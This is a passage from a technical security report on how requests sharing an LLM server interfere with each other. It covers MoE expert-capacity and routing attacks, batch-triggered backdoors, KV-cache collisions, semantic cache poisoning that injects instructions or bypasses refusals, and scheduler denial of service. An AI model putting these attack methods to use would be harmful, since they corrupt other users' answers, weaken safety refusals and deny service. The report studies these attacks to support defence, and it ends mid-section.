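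The attacker had far more power than an ordinary customer. They knew the victim's prompt, supplied everything else in the batch, saw how the scores for the victim's answer changed, and always put the victim last. The attack failed when the victim came first. Even then, a request is not fully protected, because the server assigns every token's first-choice expert before any second choices. An attacker's first choices can therefore still take the victim's place at its second-choice expert.

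Hayes and colleagues also tried the finished attack prompts on two other sums. The probability of the right answer fell slightly in both cases, but only one answer became wrong. An attacker might therefore not need to know the victim's exact prompt, but two sums are very little evidence.

The attack worked when each expert could hold 20% or 40% of the tokens in the batch (capacity factors of 0.8 and 1.6). It failed at 50% (a factor of 2) and at every higher limit the researchers tested. However, the attacker controlled 84 of the 96 tokens, enough in principle to fill an expert that could hold 80% of the batch. A successful attack may therefore exist at limits between 50% and 80%. The researchers searched by trial and error, a method they call extremely inefficient, and could have missed it.

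Another test used access to the model's internals to target one expert, which had a limit of 20 tokens. Six of the victim's 12 tokens had been using that expert, and the attack displaced all six within 28 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues suggest several defences, and their attack failed against each:

- **Remove the limit.** This is the only complete defence, because no expert can then turn a token away.
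- **Raise the capacity factor.** The attacker then has to send more tokens to the same expert.
- **Shuffle the batch.** The attacker can no longer make sure that the victim comes last. For a sensitive request, the server could also run the batch in two different orders and compare the answers.
- **Choose experts partly at random.** If the gate's scores set only the probability of using each expert, the attacker cannot predict which ones to fill. But the same prompt could then get different answers even under greedy decoding.

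Competition for experts can also leak information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker can use dropped tokens to recover another user's prompt. The attacker needs full access to the model, control over the position of each request, and the ability to repeatedly put the victim's prompt in a batch with their own. The model must also use expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks tokens from the whole batch instead of each token going to its own highest-scoring experts. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* identifies this kind of routing as a way MoE models can accidentally break the separation between requests.

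### Whether servers drop tokens today

The attack on Mixtral probably does not work against most current endpoints, because dropping tokens seems to be uncommon during inference. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that existing MoE models often use a "dropless" strategy during inference, even though some drop tokens during training. DeepSeek-V3, for example, handles busy experts by keeping extra copies of them on other GPUs.

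Speed tests on vLLM, described below, also suggest that it does not tightly limit the number of tokens sent to each expert by default. On some models, sending many tokens to the same experts made the expert calculations take about three times as long. This could not have happened if the server had kept each expert close to an even share of the tokens.

Neither source shows what commercial providers do. A customer cannot see an endpoint's capacity settings, and a provider could change them without changing the model's name.

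### Overloading experts to slow everyone down

If an expert has no capacity limit, an attacker cannot use up its places but can still slow it down. Providers often spread a large model's experts over several GPUs (expert parallelism). The GPUs must combine their results at every layer before any of them can continue, so they all wait for the busiest one.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found a type of prompt that makes the gates send nearly every token to the same few experts. The attacker does not need to know anything about the model's internal structure. The researchers also worked out the worst possible overload, meaning how many times its fair share of work the busiest GPU could receive:

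overload = min(*k*, *m*) × *G* ÷ *k*

where *k* is the number of experts per token, *m* the number of experts on each GPU and *G* the number of GPUs. With Mixtral on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert and each token uses two, so the limit is 1 × 8 ÷ 2 = 4. In that case two GPUs do all the expert calculations and six do none.

The actual delays are smaller because an attacker cannot choose which experts the tokens go to, these experts may be on different GPUs, and the attack does not affect other parts of the calculation, such as attention. The researchers tested 13 models on their own machines, using batches of 16,384 prompt tokens. The table gives the time to first token when the attacker sent half of the requests, as a multiple of the time without an attack.

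| Model | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.07 | 1.61 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.03 | 1.50 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Kimi-Linear (instruction-tuned) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.01 | 1.07 | – |

Across all 13 models, the attack raised the delay on eight GPUs to between 1.07 and 1.65 times normal. The batches contained the same number of tokens with and without the attack, so the extra delay came from where the tokens were routed. This distinguishes the attack from ordinary scheduler overload, in which an attacker sends too much work.

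Huang and colleagues give more prominence to a larger increase, of up to 148%, but it applies to batches made up entirely of attack requests. Other tenants have no requests in those batches, though they may have to wait for them to finish. Even the figures in the table assume that the attacker supplies half of the work, which would be difficult on a large endpoint.

The researchers also tested eight models through commercial interfaces. Their attack prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to produce a first token as normal prompts of the same length. They timed only their own requests, which they sent at a low rate to avoid disrupting the services, so the test does not show that other users had to wait. The largest increase, 4.7 times for Kimi-Linear, is well above the 1.63 times they measured for that model on 32 of their own GPUs when every request was an attack. Either the provider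 arranged its machines very differently or something other than busy experts contributed to the delay.

Providers can reduce the problem by putting the experts that attract these tokens on different GPUs. In a simulation with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs, this cut the researchers' measure of concentration by 36.7%. It could not help Llama 4 Scout, which uses only one expert per token. Some systems also move experts when the load changes, but this may happen only every ten minutes or so, and an attack can work between moves. Huang and colleagues recommend that providers limit the number of GPUs they spread the experts across, although this gives up some of the efficiency of expert parallelism.

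### How faster serving could bring the dependence back

A capacity limit also reduces these delays, because it keeps any expert from falling far behind the others. But the server then has to drop or reroute the tokens that exceed the limit, which can alter answers.

Limiting the load on each expert can make a model much faster even without an attacker. He et al. found that on ordinary test questions, the busiest expert in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, could receive more than seven times the average load. When they limited each expert in Mixtral to 1.5 times the average load, the model ran 1.87 times as fast. About 12% of tokens exceeded this limit, but the average score on nine tests fell only from 74.3 to 73.8. When those tokens could use experts with spare capacity on the same GPU, the score was 74.5.

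The server's rule for dropping tokens strongly affects the model's performance. With a capacity factor of 1.5, OLMoE's average score was 55.1 when the server dropped whichever tokens came last, and 63.1 when it dropped those with the lowest gate scores. Without a limit, the average was 64.0. Dropping by score also makes the order of the batch irrelevant, which removes one of the attacker's advantages in the Mixtral experiment. The attacker would instead need tokens that score higher than the victim's for the same expert. He et al. apply the limit separately to the tokens that start on each GPU, so a victim competes only with requests that share that GPU.

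These small losses are averages over ordinary questions. Nobody was trying to fill a particular expert, so the results do not show how much an attacker could lower the quality of one victim's answer.

Batch-aware expert selection, another way to save time, can create the same dependence without a capacity limit. Different requests use different experts, so the GPU may have to read most of the experts' weights at every step. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 used 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 used 95%. Batch-aware selection reduces this reading by loading only some of the experts and making the requests share them.

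Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, for example, load a fixed number of experts at each layer and step. For each expert *u*, their method estimates how much the batch would lose without it:

*D*ᵤ = Σₜ *w*ₜᵤ² *e*ₜᵤ

The sum runs over the tokens *t* that would normally use the expert, *w*ₜᵤ is the gate's weight for that expert, and *e*ₜᵤ is the predicted squared size of the expert's output. The server loads the experts with the highest totals. If a token's expert is not loaded, the token uses the next-best loaded expert.

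Because the method adds up losses over the whole batch, an expert that many requests need can displace one that only the pharmacy's request needs. An attacker who sends several similar requests could therefore affect which experts remain available to the pharmacy. Abbasi and colleagues were trying to make serving faster and did not test this attack.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 16 requests in the batch, loading 16 of the 128 experts made the model 60% faster and lowered its average score on eight tests only from 82.50 to 82.47. Loading ten made it 73% faster but lowered the average to 76.38. The score on one set of school mathematics problems rose slightly, while the score on one programming test fell from 78.8 to 59.8. The requests in each test batch were probably all of the same kind, and so probably needed similar experts. A request unlike the others in its batch might lose more accuracy.

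*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) limits the influence of neighbouring requests by guaranteeing each token a few of its highest-scoring experts, whatever else is in the batch. It fills the token's remaining places with experts that the server has loaded for other tokens, and these also affect quality. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 43.0 on average with one guaranteed expert and 70.2 with two.

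These are research methods, and it is unclear whether any large commercial endpoint uses them. A provider that adopts one should evaluate how it changes the isolation between tenants as well as how much it improves speed.

### Attackers who supply the model

Some attacks on MoE models require the attacker to provide the model. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, hid a backdoor in image-recognition models, so that an image with a particular mark would get the attacker's chosen label. They trained one layer to respond to the mark and a later layer to cancel that response. In batches of up to 32 images, the later layer cancelled the response, and marked images got the attacker's label less than 9% of the time. In batches of 128, many tokens overflowed the later layer's experts, and the attack succeeded 76% to 87% of the time.

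Four standard backdoor tests, run with batches of 32, did not find the real backdoor. To find such a backdoor, an operator has to test the model at the batch sizes it will handle in service.

Expert capacity grows with the number of tokens, so a large batch alone would not activate this backdoor. The attacker also supplied code that lowered the capacity factor for large batches and dropped the highest-priority tokens first. An ordinary customer cannot change the weights, code or capacity settings. They might make batches larger by sending more requests, but that would help only if somebody had already planted the backdoor and the victim's image carried the mark. Zou and colleagues tested only image models, and say that language models would need a different trigger and further analysis.

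Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, used a similar position to delay requests. They altered only the gates of an open model, so that a secret phrase sent more than 92% of a prompt's expert assignments to experts on one GPU. With Mixtral on four GPUs, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 1.43 times as long for their first token as under normal traffic, and the server processed 14% fewer tokens. The attacker had to know which GPU would hold which experts and get the provider to install the altered model. After that, anyone who knew the phrase could trigger the delay through an ordinary account.

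The researchers' defence counts how much work each GPU receives over 24 prompts and raises an alarm if the busiest gets more than 1.3 times the average. The ratio of busiest to average was 1.04 for normal traffic and 3.78 when every prompt contained the phrase. The alarm worked when at least 20% of prompts contained the phrase, but not at 10%. The check can be run without knowing the phrase, so it might also detect the overload that Huang and colleagues caused in unmodified models.

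### Refusals

No published experiment appears to have tested whether competition for experts makes a model refuse less often. The Mixtral attack changed the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

*Large Language Lobotomy* (2026) describes a jailbreak that silences some of an MoE model's experts, which suggests that losing the wrong expert could weaken a refusal. But an attacker may not find a small group of experts that produces refusals alone. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) suppressed refusals in three open models by altering their internal values. Altering individual experts had on average only 54% of the effect of altering the whole layer at the same place. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the model and does not depend on a single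 mechanism.

*RASET* (2026) reports that the gates use much the same experts whether a model refuses a harmful prompt or complies with it. Blocking those experts might therefore spoil both kinds of answer instead of turning a refusal into compliance. But the pharmacy's customer may have asked a question on which the model is almost evenly divided, and losing an expert could easily change the scores more than rounding does.

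Abbasi and colleagues, like others who work on batch-aware selection, use the full model to process the prompt and restrict the experts only while it generates the answer. Neighbouring requests therefore could not affect the first token of the answer in this way, but they could affect later tokens, when the model may still switch from refusing to answering. If a capacity limit also applied to prompts, neighbouring requests could affect the first token too.

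To test directly whether competition for experts affects refusals, researchers could put a harmful prompt in a batch of fixed size on a server with a capacity limit. The neighbouring requests would use the same experts as the prompt in one condition and different experts in the other, with the same number of tokens in both. The researchers would count lost and gained refusals, then repeat the comparison without the limit. If the difference between conditions disappeared, competition for experts would be the likely cause.

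## Cache faults that corrupt other users' answers

Requests can also affect each other through the KV cache, in both dense and MoE models. If the server loses track of which cached values belong to which text, the model may base one customer's answer partly on another customer's text or on meaningless leftover data.

### How a wrong block gets into an answer

A block of cache memory holds the keys and values for a fixed number of tokens, such as 16. When a request finishes, the server frees its blocks but usually doesn't erase them, because the next request will overwrite them.

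For prefix caching, the server labels each full block with a hash of its tokens and the previous block's label, as Miggo's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) explains in its analysis of vLLM:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *t*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ stands for the tokens in block *i*, and *h*₀ is a starting value. The labels form a chain because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. The same 16 tokens have different keys and values after a different opening, so they need a different label. When a new request arrives, the server computes its labels in order and reuses matching blocks until it reaches one that isn't in the cache.

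After a request finishes, its blocks keep their labels until memory runs short. The server then evicts old blocks, deleting their labels and giving their memory to other requests.

A shared cache can corrupt a user's answer if two different texts get the same label. The server can also miscount the requests using a block and give it to a new request while an older one is still reading it, or let a request read a block before it holds the right values. These mistakes often depend on timing. If a customer disconnects halfway through an answer, for example, the server has to free that customer's blocks while assigning blocks to others.

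Such a mistake need not cause an error message. For each new token, the model compares a query *q* with the keys *k*ⱼ of the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values *v*ⱼ:

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

and *d* is the length of each key. Keys and values left over from another request have the right format and are about the right size. The average is therefore an ordinary set of numbers, which the model turns into ordinary words. Nothing in the calculation records which text a value came from.

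### Searching for faults with timed requests

GRIEF, a tool that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests servers for faults that appear only when requests overlap. Each test uses a trace, which is a list of valid requests with the time to send each one and, in some cases, to cancel it. GRIEF runs the trace on a live server and records delays, memory use and cache events. If a trace produces something unusual, GRIEF makes new versions of it by shifting requests in time, adding or removing them, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it can join a trace that fills the cache to one that makes memory run short.

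Some requests in a trace have identical prompts, so a difference between their answers must come from the server. But rounding can also cause differences, so GRIEF runs suspicious traces again with greedy decoding and applies a rule:

1. Compare the original answer, *y*, with the new one, *y*′. If they are identical, dismiss the case.
2. Otherwise, find the first position *p* where they differ. The text before that point is the same in both answers.
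3. In the new run, look up the log-probability of each of the two tokens at that position (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it). Calculate the gap between them: Δ = *L*ₚ(*y*′ₚ) − *L*ₚ(*y*ₚ).
4. If the original token is among the most likely candidates in the new run and Δ is below a set tolerance, treat the difference as a near-tie and discard it.
5. Otherwise, count it as a fault.

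Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and the pharmacy's answer began with "You" on the busy server and "I" in the new run. If the log-probabilities in the new run are −0.71 for "You" and −0.68 for "I", the gap is 0.03 and GRIEF discards the case. If they are −6 and −0.01, the gap is 5.99, rounding is very unlikely to explain "You", and GRIEF counts a fault.

The rule therefore excludes refusal flips that come from near-ties. It also depends on the tolerance. In the BlockLock example, one logit moved by 0.125 with no other request present, so with a tolerance below that, the rule could misclassify rounding as a fault.

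For some faults, the server's record of its cache blocks gives GRIEF more direct evidence. It might show, for instance, that the server computed a block with one adapter and reused it for a request with another. GRIEF reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a model with half a billion parameters. Of the 15 potential vulnerabilities they report, two have CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws. Their table lists only 13: seven involving corrupted state or poor isolation, four slowdowns and two crashes. Developers confirmed all seven state and isolation faults, five in vLLM and two in SGLang.

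### Wrong answers to mathematics problems

Zhao and colleagues tested one of the vLLM faults on Qwen3-8B to find out what a victim would notice. The victim's prompts came from GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, and from a harder version of it. The model answered each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the fault, with ten trials in each condition. The researchers counted an answer as corrupted if the final number became wrong or the model stopped using the expected marker for its final answer.

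The answers stayed stable when the other request was normal, but with the trigger request some became wrong while remaining fluent. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when it ran the problem alone. With the trigger request, it answered 63 in all ten because it left out the first 24.

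Zhao and colleagues call this symptom "confident value pollution". Another, "reasoning-chain disturbance", makes the model repeat, extend or skip its reasoning. In a problem about chicken feed, the model reached the right answer, 20 cups, then questioned it and kept repeating the calculation until the text broke off. The paper lists the corrupted answer as 40, but the model never gave that answer. The scoring program took the last number in the unfinished text. In the third, "answer-first reasoning confusion", the model states an answer before doing any reasoning and then tries to justify it.

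The researchers describe individual cases and do not report what share of the problems went wrong. The test therefore shows what a corrupted answer can look like but not how likely a victim is to get one.

They also tried three unrelated texts in the trigger request: the one that GRIEF had generated, a repeated string and a long series of digits. Each affected victim got exactly the same corrupted answer, bit for bit, with all three. If the attacker's words had entered the victim's calculation, changing them would have changed the keys and values, and probably some of the answers. In the notation used earlier, if *a* and *b* are attacks with the same timing but different texts,

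*f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*ₐ) = *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*_b) ≠ *f*(*x*, *w*, *r*, *s*₀).

The attacker can disrupt the answer but can't control what it says. For example, they might make the pharmacy's chatbot give the wrong number of tablets, but they could not choose the number by changing what they wrote.

This result also conflicts with part of the paper's explanation, which says the first symptom is a wrong value copied from another request. The value could not have come from the trigger request, because changing that request's text did not change the answer. Leftover values from something identical in every run could still be the cause.

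### Stale memory or ordinary rounding

It is now uncertain whether CVE-2026-7141, a reported fault in vLLM up to version 0.19.0, corrupts the cache at all. The CVE entry, dated April 27, 2026, describes the fault as an uninitialized resource, meaning that the program uses memory before writing the right contents to it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy of the entry from May 1, names a patch and recommends installing it. But according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy from August 25, the fault's existence is disputed and the proposed patch did not fix the problem. This later copy quotes a third party who suggests that the server merely grouped the requests differently as their arrival times varied, and that this changed the rounding.

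SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* gives the stale-memory explanation in more detail. A request's last block is often only partly full, and the unused places may still hold values from an earlier request. The model gives those places zero weight, but if a leftover value is infinite or not a valid number, multiplying it by zero gives an invalid number instead of zero. This could disturb an answer. However, invalid numbers usually spread through the rest of the calculation and produce gibberish, while the corrupted answers in the experiment were fluent. SentinelOne's page is also not very reliable, since SentinelOne calls the flaw "remote code execution" in the title, which the official entry does not support.

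*KV block corruption in base scheduler*, a summary of the original bug report, reports that the fault appeared with prefix caching off and four or five requests running at once. According to an answer on vLLM's forum (*Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*), vLLM does not look for matching blocks from other requests when prefix caching is off. This rules out a wrong label as the cause and leaves faulty memory handling or rounding.

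The differences in the two examples above look a lot like the effects of rounding. In the problem about baby outfits, the normal and corrupted answers are identical until one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". In the chicken problem, they diverge where one has "3 cups per chicken times 20 chickens" and the other "20 chickens x 3 cups". If two equally good wordings were almost equally likely, a tiny change could have switched the model from one to the other, and it could then have made an ordinary mistake later in the answer.

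Rounding would also explain why the attacker's words made no difference, if the three texts were the same length. The answers stayed stable alongside a normal request, but that rules out rounding only if the normal request matched the trigger request in length and timing.

However, Zhao and colleagues report that vLLM's developers confirmed the fault, and GRIEF's rule should have discarded near-ties. The log-probabilities where the answers diverged would show whether these were near-ties.

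*vLLM Fix*, an advisory linked to this CVE number, describes a change that sets cache memory to zero. If this was the patch that failed, stale memory is a less likely explanation, because the change would have erased any leftover data. The bug report's summary lists the problem as fixed by a different change, which contradicts the official entry, so an operator's update may not have solved it.

Running the same trace in vLLM's batch-invariant mode would be a better test. If the wrong answers persisted, rounding could not be the main cause, and if they disappeared, rounding would be the likely explanation, though the mode also changes some other parts of the server. The dispute does not affect the other six confirmed faults in the group, but the evidence of wrong answers to mathematics problems comes from the disputed fault.

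### When two texts share a label

An earlier vLLM fault, CVE-2025-25183, did involve labels. vLLM used to compute them with Python's built-in hash function, which isn't designed to stop people from finding collisions (different inputs with the same hash). The chain of labels began with the hash of None, Python's marker for an empty value. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, this hash became a predictable constant in Python 3.12.

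There are far more possible texts than labels, so some texts must share a label. This almost never happens by accident: if labels are 64 bits long and the cache holds a million of them, the chance that any two match is about 1 in 37 million. But if the starting value is predictable, an attacker can compute labels on their own machine and search for a match. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183*, someone who knew a prompt in use could then fill the cache with a different prompt that had the same label.

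Suppose the pharmacy's instructions begin by telling the model never to recommend more than the dose on the packet, and the attacker finds a text whose first block has the same label as the first block of those instructions. If the attacker's block is in the cache when a customer asks about painkillers, the server reuses it. The model then answers as if the conversation had begun with the attacker's text, possibly without the rule about doses. Here the attacker's words could steer the answer, as in a prompt injection.

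This attack would be hard to carry out. A text with the right label might not make much sense as an instruction. The pharmacy's own block would also be in the cache for much of the day, and during that time the attacker's request would reuse the pharmacy's values instead of storing new ones. MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) rates the severity at 2.6 out of 10. Miggo's page, last updated in February 2025, lists the flaw as not in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

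vLLM repaired the fault in version 0.7.2. The change, by the developer russellb (2025), in *Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching*, made the starting value unpredictable again, so that an attacker could no longer work out the labels in advance. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* recommends going further and using a stronger hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody is known to have found a collision. The server could also store each block's tokens and compare them before reusing the block, which would catch any collision.

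Giving each tenant a separate cache, which stops timing leaks, would also prevent these collisions. The server can do this by adding a secret value, called a salt, to each tenant's hashes. Labels also have to include anything else that affects the cached values, such as the adapter. Otherwise, two customers with the same text but different adapters could share a block that is right for only one of them. None of these measures helps if a correctly labeled block has the wrong contents.

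### Caches that match similar questions

Some services store whole answers and reuse them for similar questions. A semantic cache uses an embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. If *k* is a stored question and *q* is a new one, they match when

cos(E(*k*), E(*q*)) ≥ τ

where E is the embedding model, the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is a threshold. After a match, the service returns the stored answer without running the language model.

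If a service reuses stored answers for requests with similar embeddings, an attacker can exploit this without any fault in the software. The attacker sends a request that makes the model give a harmful answer and whose embedding is close to that of a common question. The service stores the answer and later returns it to someone who asks that question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this semantic cache poisoning in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*.

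Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that the risk is inherent in the design of semantic caches. A secure hash changes completely when one character of the text changes, so a near match doesn't help an attacker. A semantic cache, however, must accept near matches to save any work. The researchers automated the search for requests that match a chosen question and tested two versions of the attack. One checked each candidate on the target service, and the other first used a substitute embedding model to save time.

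| Share of victims' questions that matched the attacker's entry | Checking on the target | Using a substitute first |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure API Management | 88.3% | 86.7% |

On GPTCache, 81.1% and 77.1% of the victims' questions got an answer that followed the attacker's instruction. In a test where the service also cached an AI agent's use of other programs, the agent's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In another demonstration, a financial agent sold 5,000 shares after its user asked only about market news.

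However, the attacker prepared each request for one particular question, and the victim then asked exactly that question. Real users would phrase it in different ways, and some versions might not match. Success rates also fell from 92% to 94% when the attacker and the service used the same embedding model to between 50% and 87% when they used different ones.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested a research cache design that reuses the KV cache for prompts with similar meanings instead of identical openings. Between 80% and 86% of the victims' prompts matched the attacker's entry. A provider that loosened its prefix cache to match prompts by meaning would make deliberate collisions much easier.

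Semantic cache poisoning is a borderline case for this report. The attacker sends valid requests and never sees or edits the victim's prompt, but largely controls the answer the victim receives, even though the model generates it. An attacker who disrupts a KV cache doesn't have that control. Someone who poisons a semantic cache can also choose victims by topic, and the attack can keep working long after they stop sending requests, until the stored answer expires.

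The guide to AWS that Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite explains how to build a semantic cache with AWS services, so the victims may all be users of the same application, such as the pharmacy's customers, rather than separate tenants. The provider would then see only one tenant, as it does when an application puts several users' questions in one prompt.

### Defending semantic caches

A salt helps less here than it does with a hash, because two similar questions usually still get similar embeddings when the service adds the same secret text to every question first. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, adding a salt lowered the share of matches by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stops the attack on other users, but the service then saves much less work.

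*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares answers as well as questions. When a question matches a stored one, a small model writes about the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the service returns the stored answer only if the two begin similarly. Liang and colleagues report that this reduced attackers' successful matches to nearly zero and kept over 90% of legitimate ones.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, look for a sign of tampering in the stored question. An attacker usually has to combine a version of the victim's question with extra text that produces the harmful answer. Removing the extra text should make the stored question more similar to the victim's. The researchers measure this as

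DG(*k*, *q*) = maxₛ cos(E(*s*), E(*q*)) − cos(E(*k*), E(*q*))

where *s* ranges over shortened versions of *k*. A harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" can also give a positive result. A second check therefore looks for signs that the removed text influenced the stored answer, and the service rejects the match only if both checks find a problem.

The comparison of defences used about 2,400 poisoned entries, with answers from Qwen3-8B. Each defence was set to reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

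| Defence | Reworded question | Question with a wrong answer added | Injected instruction with optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Stricter threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Salt | 18.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| Deletion and answer checks | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The salt's results are much better in the last column than in the earlier test of the same kind of attack. Most of the improvement probably came from the stricter threshold, which stopped nearly all of these attacks even without a salt.

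LaCache did much worse on added wrong answers than its developers' results suggest. Its guarantee assumes that the harmful answer differs clearly in meaning from the correct one, so it can miss a wrong fact in an otherwise similar sentence. But Zhang, Yao and colleagues were testing LaCache as a competitor to their own method, partly on attacks they had designed. Their method adds about 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds per match, compared with 4.4 seconds for the judge.

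Semantic caches can also give wrong answers without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, using a match threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches were between prompts labeled equivalent in the benchmark. A service with similar traffic and settings would often return an unsuitable answer, so an operator should measure that error rate before estimating how much an attack adds.

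### Lost refusals

None of these studies measured how often cache corruption makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested mathematics problems, and the studies of semantic caches counted matches and wrong or malicious answers. Liang and colleagues mention the opposite harm, in which a victim gets a refusal instead of a useful answer.

A corrupted KV cache could plausibly make a model answer a harmful question it would normally refuse, since wrong values could hide the dangerous part of the question or the instruction to refuse it. They could also make the model refuse a harmless question. Researchers could measure both effects by repeating the three-condition test with harmful and borderline prompts, following a paired protocol like Kadadekar's.

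A semantic cache can bypass a refusal more simply, because the model never processes the new question. Suppose an adult asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much aspirin to take, and the service stores the answer. If a parent then asks about a ten-year-old and the cache matches the two questions, the parent gets the adult dose, even though the model might have warned against giving a child any aspirin. LaCache would probably catch many such cases, because a refusal and a helpful answer usually differ in their first few words.

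## Overload that starves other users or their safety checks

Even when every cached value is correct, tenants can harm each other by using up the replica's memory or processing time. The victim's answer then arrives late or not at all. The delay can become a safety problem if a filter fails to check an answer in time, or if the service sends the request to a weaker model.

### What happens when memory runs short

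A scheduler keeps a queue of waiting requests and a list of running ones. The length of each prompt is known in advance but the length of the answer is not, so the scheduler cannot reserve exactly the right amount of memory. It admits a request when there is enough free memory to start it, then adds another block of cache memory whenever the answer fills the current one.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM by default admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more blocks than are free, the scheduler stops there, even if later requests would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. Suppose 20 blocks are free, the first request is a long contract that needs 500, and the pharmacy's short question behind it needs five. The pharmacy has to wait, although the GPU could start on its question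 at once.

The running requests need more blocks as their answers grow. When no blocks are left, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the waiting queue. Newer versions delete the evicted request's cache and later recompute it from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Older versions copy the cache to the computer's main memory and back. Copying back a 1.6 GB cache, which holds about 2,000 tokens on Kwon and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, takes 64 milliseconds over a 25 GB-per-second link.

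A single eviction does little harm, but when memory stays almost full, the server may keep evicting and restoring requests instead of finishing them. An attacker can then trigger an eviction by adding very little load, and the longer the evicted request, the more work it takes to restore.

While memory is plentiful, long answers barely delay anyone else. In a test by Wang and colleagues, 50% to 75% of requests came from an attack that makes a model write at great length, yet other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Continuous batching lets short requests come and go around the long ones. Later tokens took about 7% longer, because at every step the GPU has to read the cache of every running request:

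*t* ≈ *aF* ÷ *W* + *b*

Here *t* is the time per step, *F* the number of cached tokens in use, *a* the cache size per token, *W* the speed at which the GPU reads its memory, and *b* the time for everything else. On a GPU that reads 1,500 GB per second, 12 GB of cache adds 8 milliseconds to each step. Because *t* grows with all users' cached tokens, an outsider can estimate how full the memory is from the gaps between their own tokens.

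### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues built Fill and Squeeze, an attack on these rules. The attacker first fills the shared cache memory so that the server stops admitting requests, then adds just enough load to keep the server evicting and restoring requests. Promptfoo's *Fill-Squeeze Scheduler DoS*, an entry in a database of attacks on language models, reports that the attack slows other users' first token by 20 to 280 times and each later token by 1.5 to 4 times.

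Those figures do not match the main results in the current version of the paper. The table shows averages for ordinary users when the attacker sent plain-text prompts.

| Model | First token, normal | First token, attack | Each later token, normal | Each later token, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 35 ms | 194 ms |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 68 ms | 244 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 38 ms | 90 ms |

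Under Fill and Squeeze, the first token took about 68 to 742 times as long as in normal service, and later tokens took 2.4 to 5.6 times as long. The abstract gives 75 to 742 times for the first token, which leaves out the DeepSeek model. The introduction still gives a range of 20 to 280 times, but that range compares Fill and Squeeze with earlier attacks, as does the range of 1.5 to 4 times for later tokens. Fill and Squeeze did not always cause longer delays than earlier attacks. On the DeepSeek model, one earlier attack delayed first tokens by 13.29 seconds on average, more than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze did.

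The averages also don't show how unevenly the delay was spread across requests. With Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more, which contributed at least 4 seconds to the 11-second average, so many users may have noticed little delay. With Gemma3-12B, the delay was much more widespread: the average was 98 seconds, and the slowest 1% waited at least 168.

The main tests used one GPU with 48 GB of memory and vLLM's default settings, with no limit on each tenant's share of the cache. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two added enough memory to keep the attacker from causing repeated evictions, and with eight GPUs the attack failed. A large endpoint may be much harder to stall, though busy periods help the attacker because ordinary traffic already fills part of the memory.

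Promptfoo also lists SGLang and several other serving programs as vulnerable, but Wang and colleagues tested only vLLM. Promptfoo notes that no one has documented an independent reproduction of the results.

### Starvation by a single client

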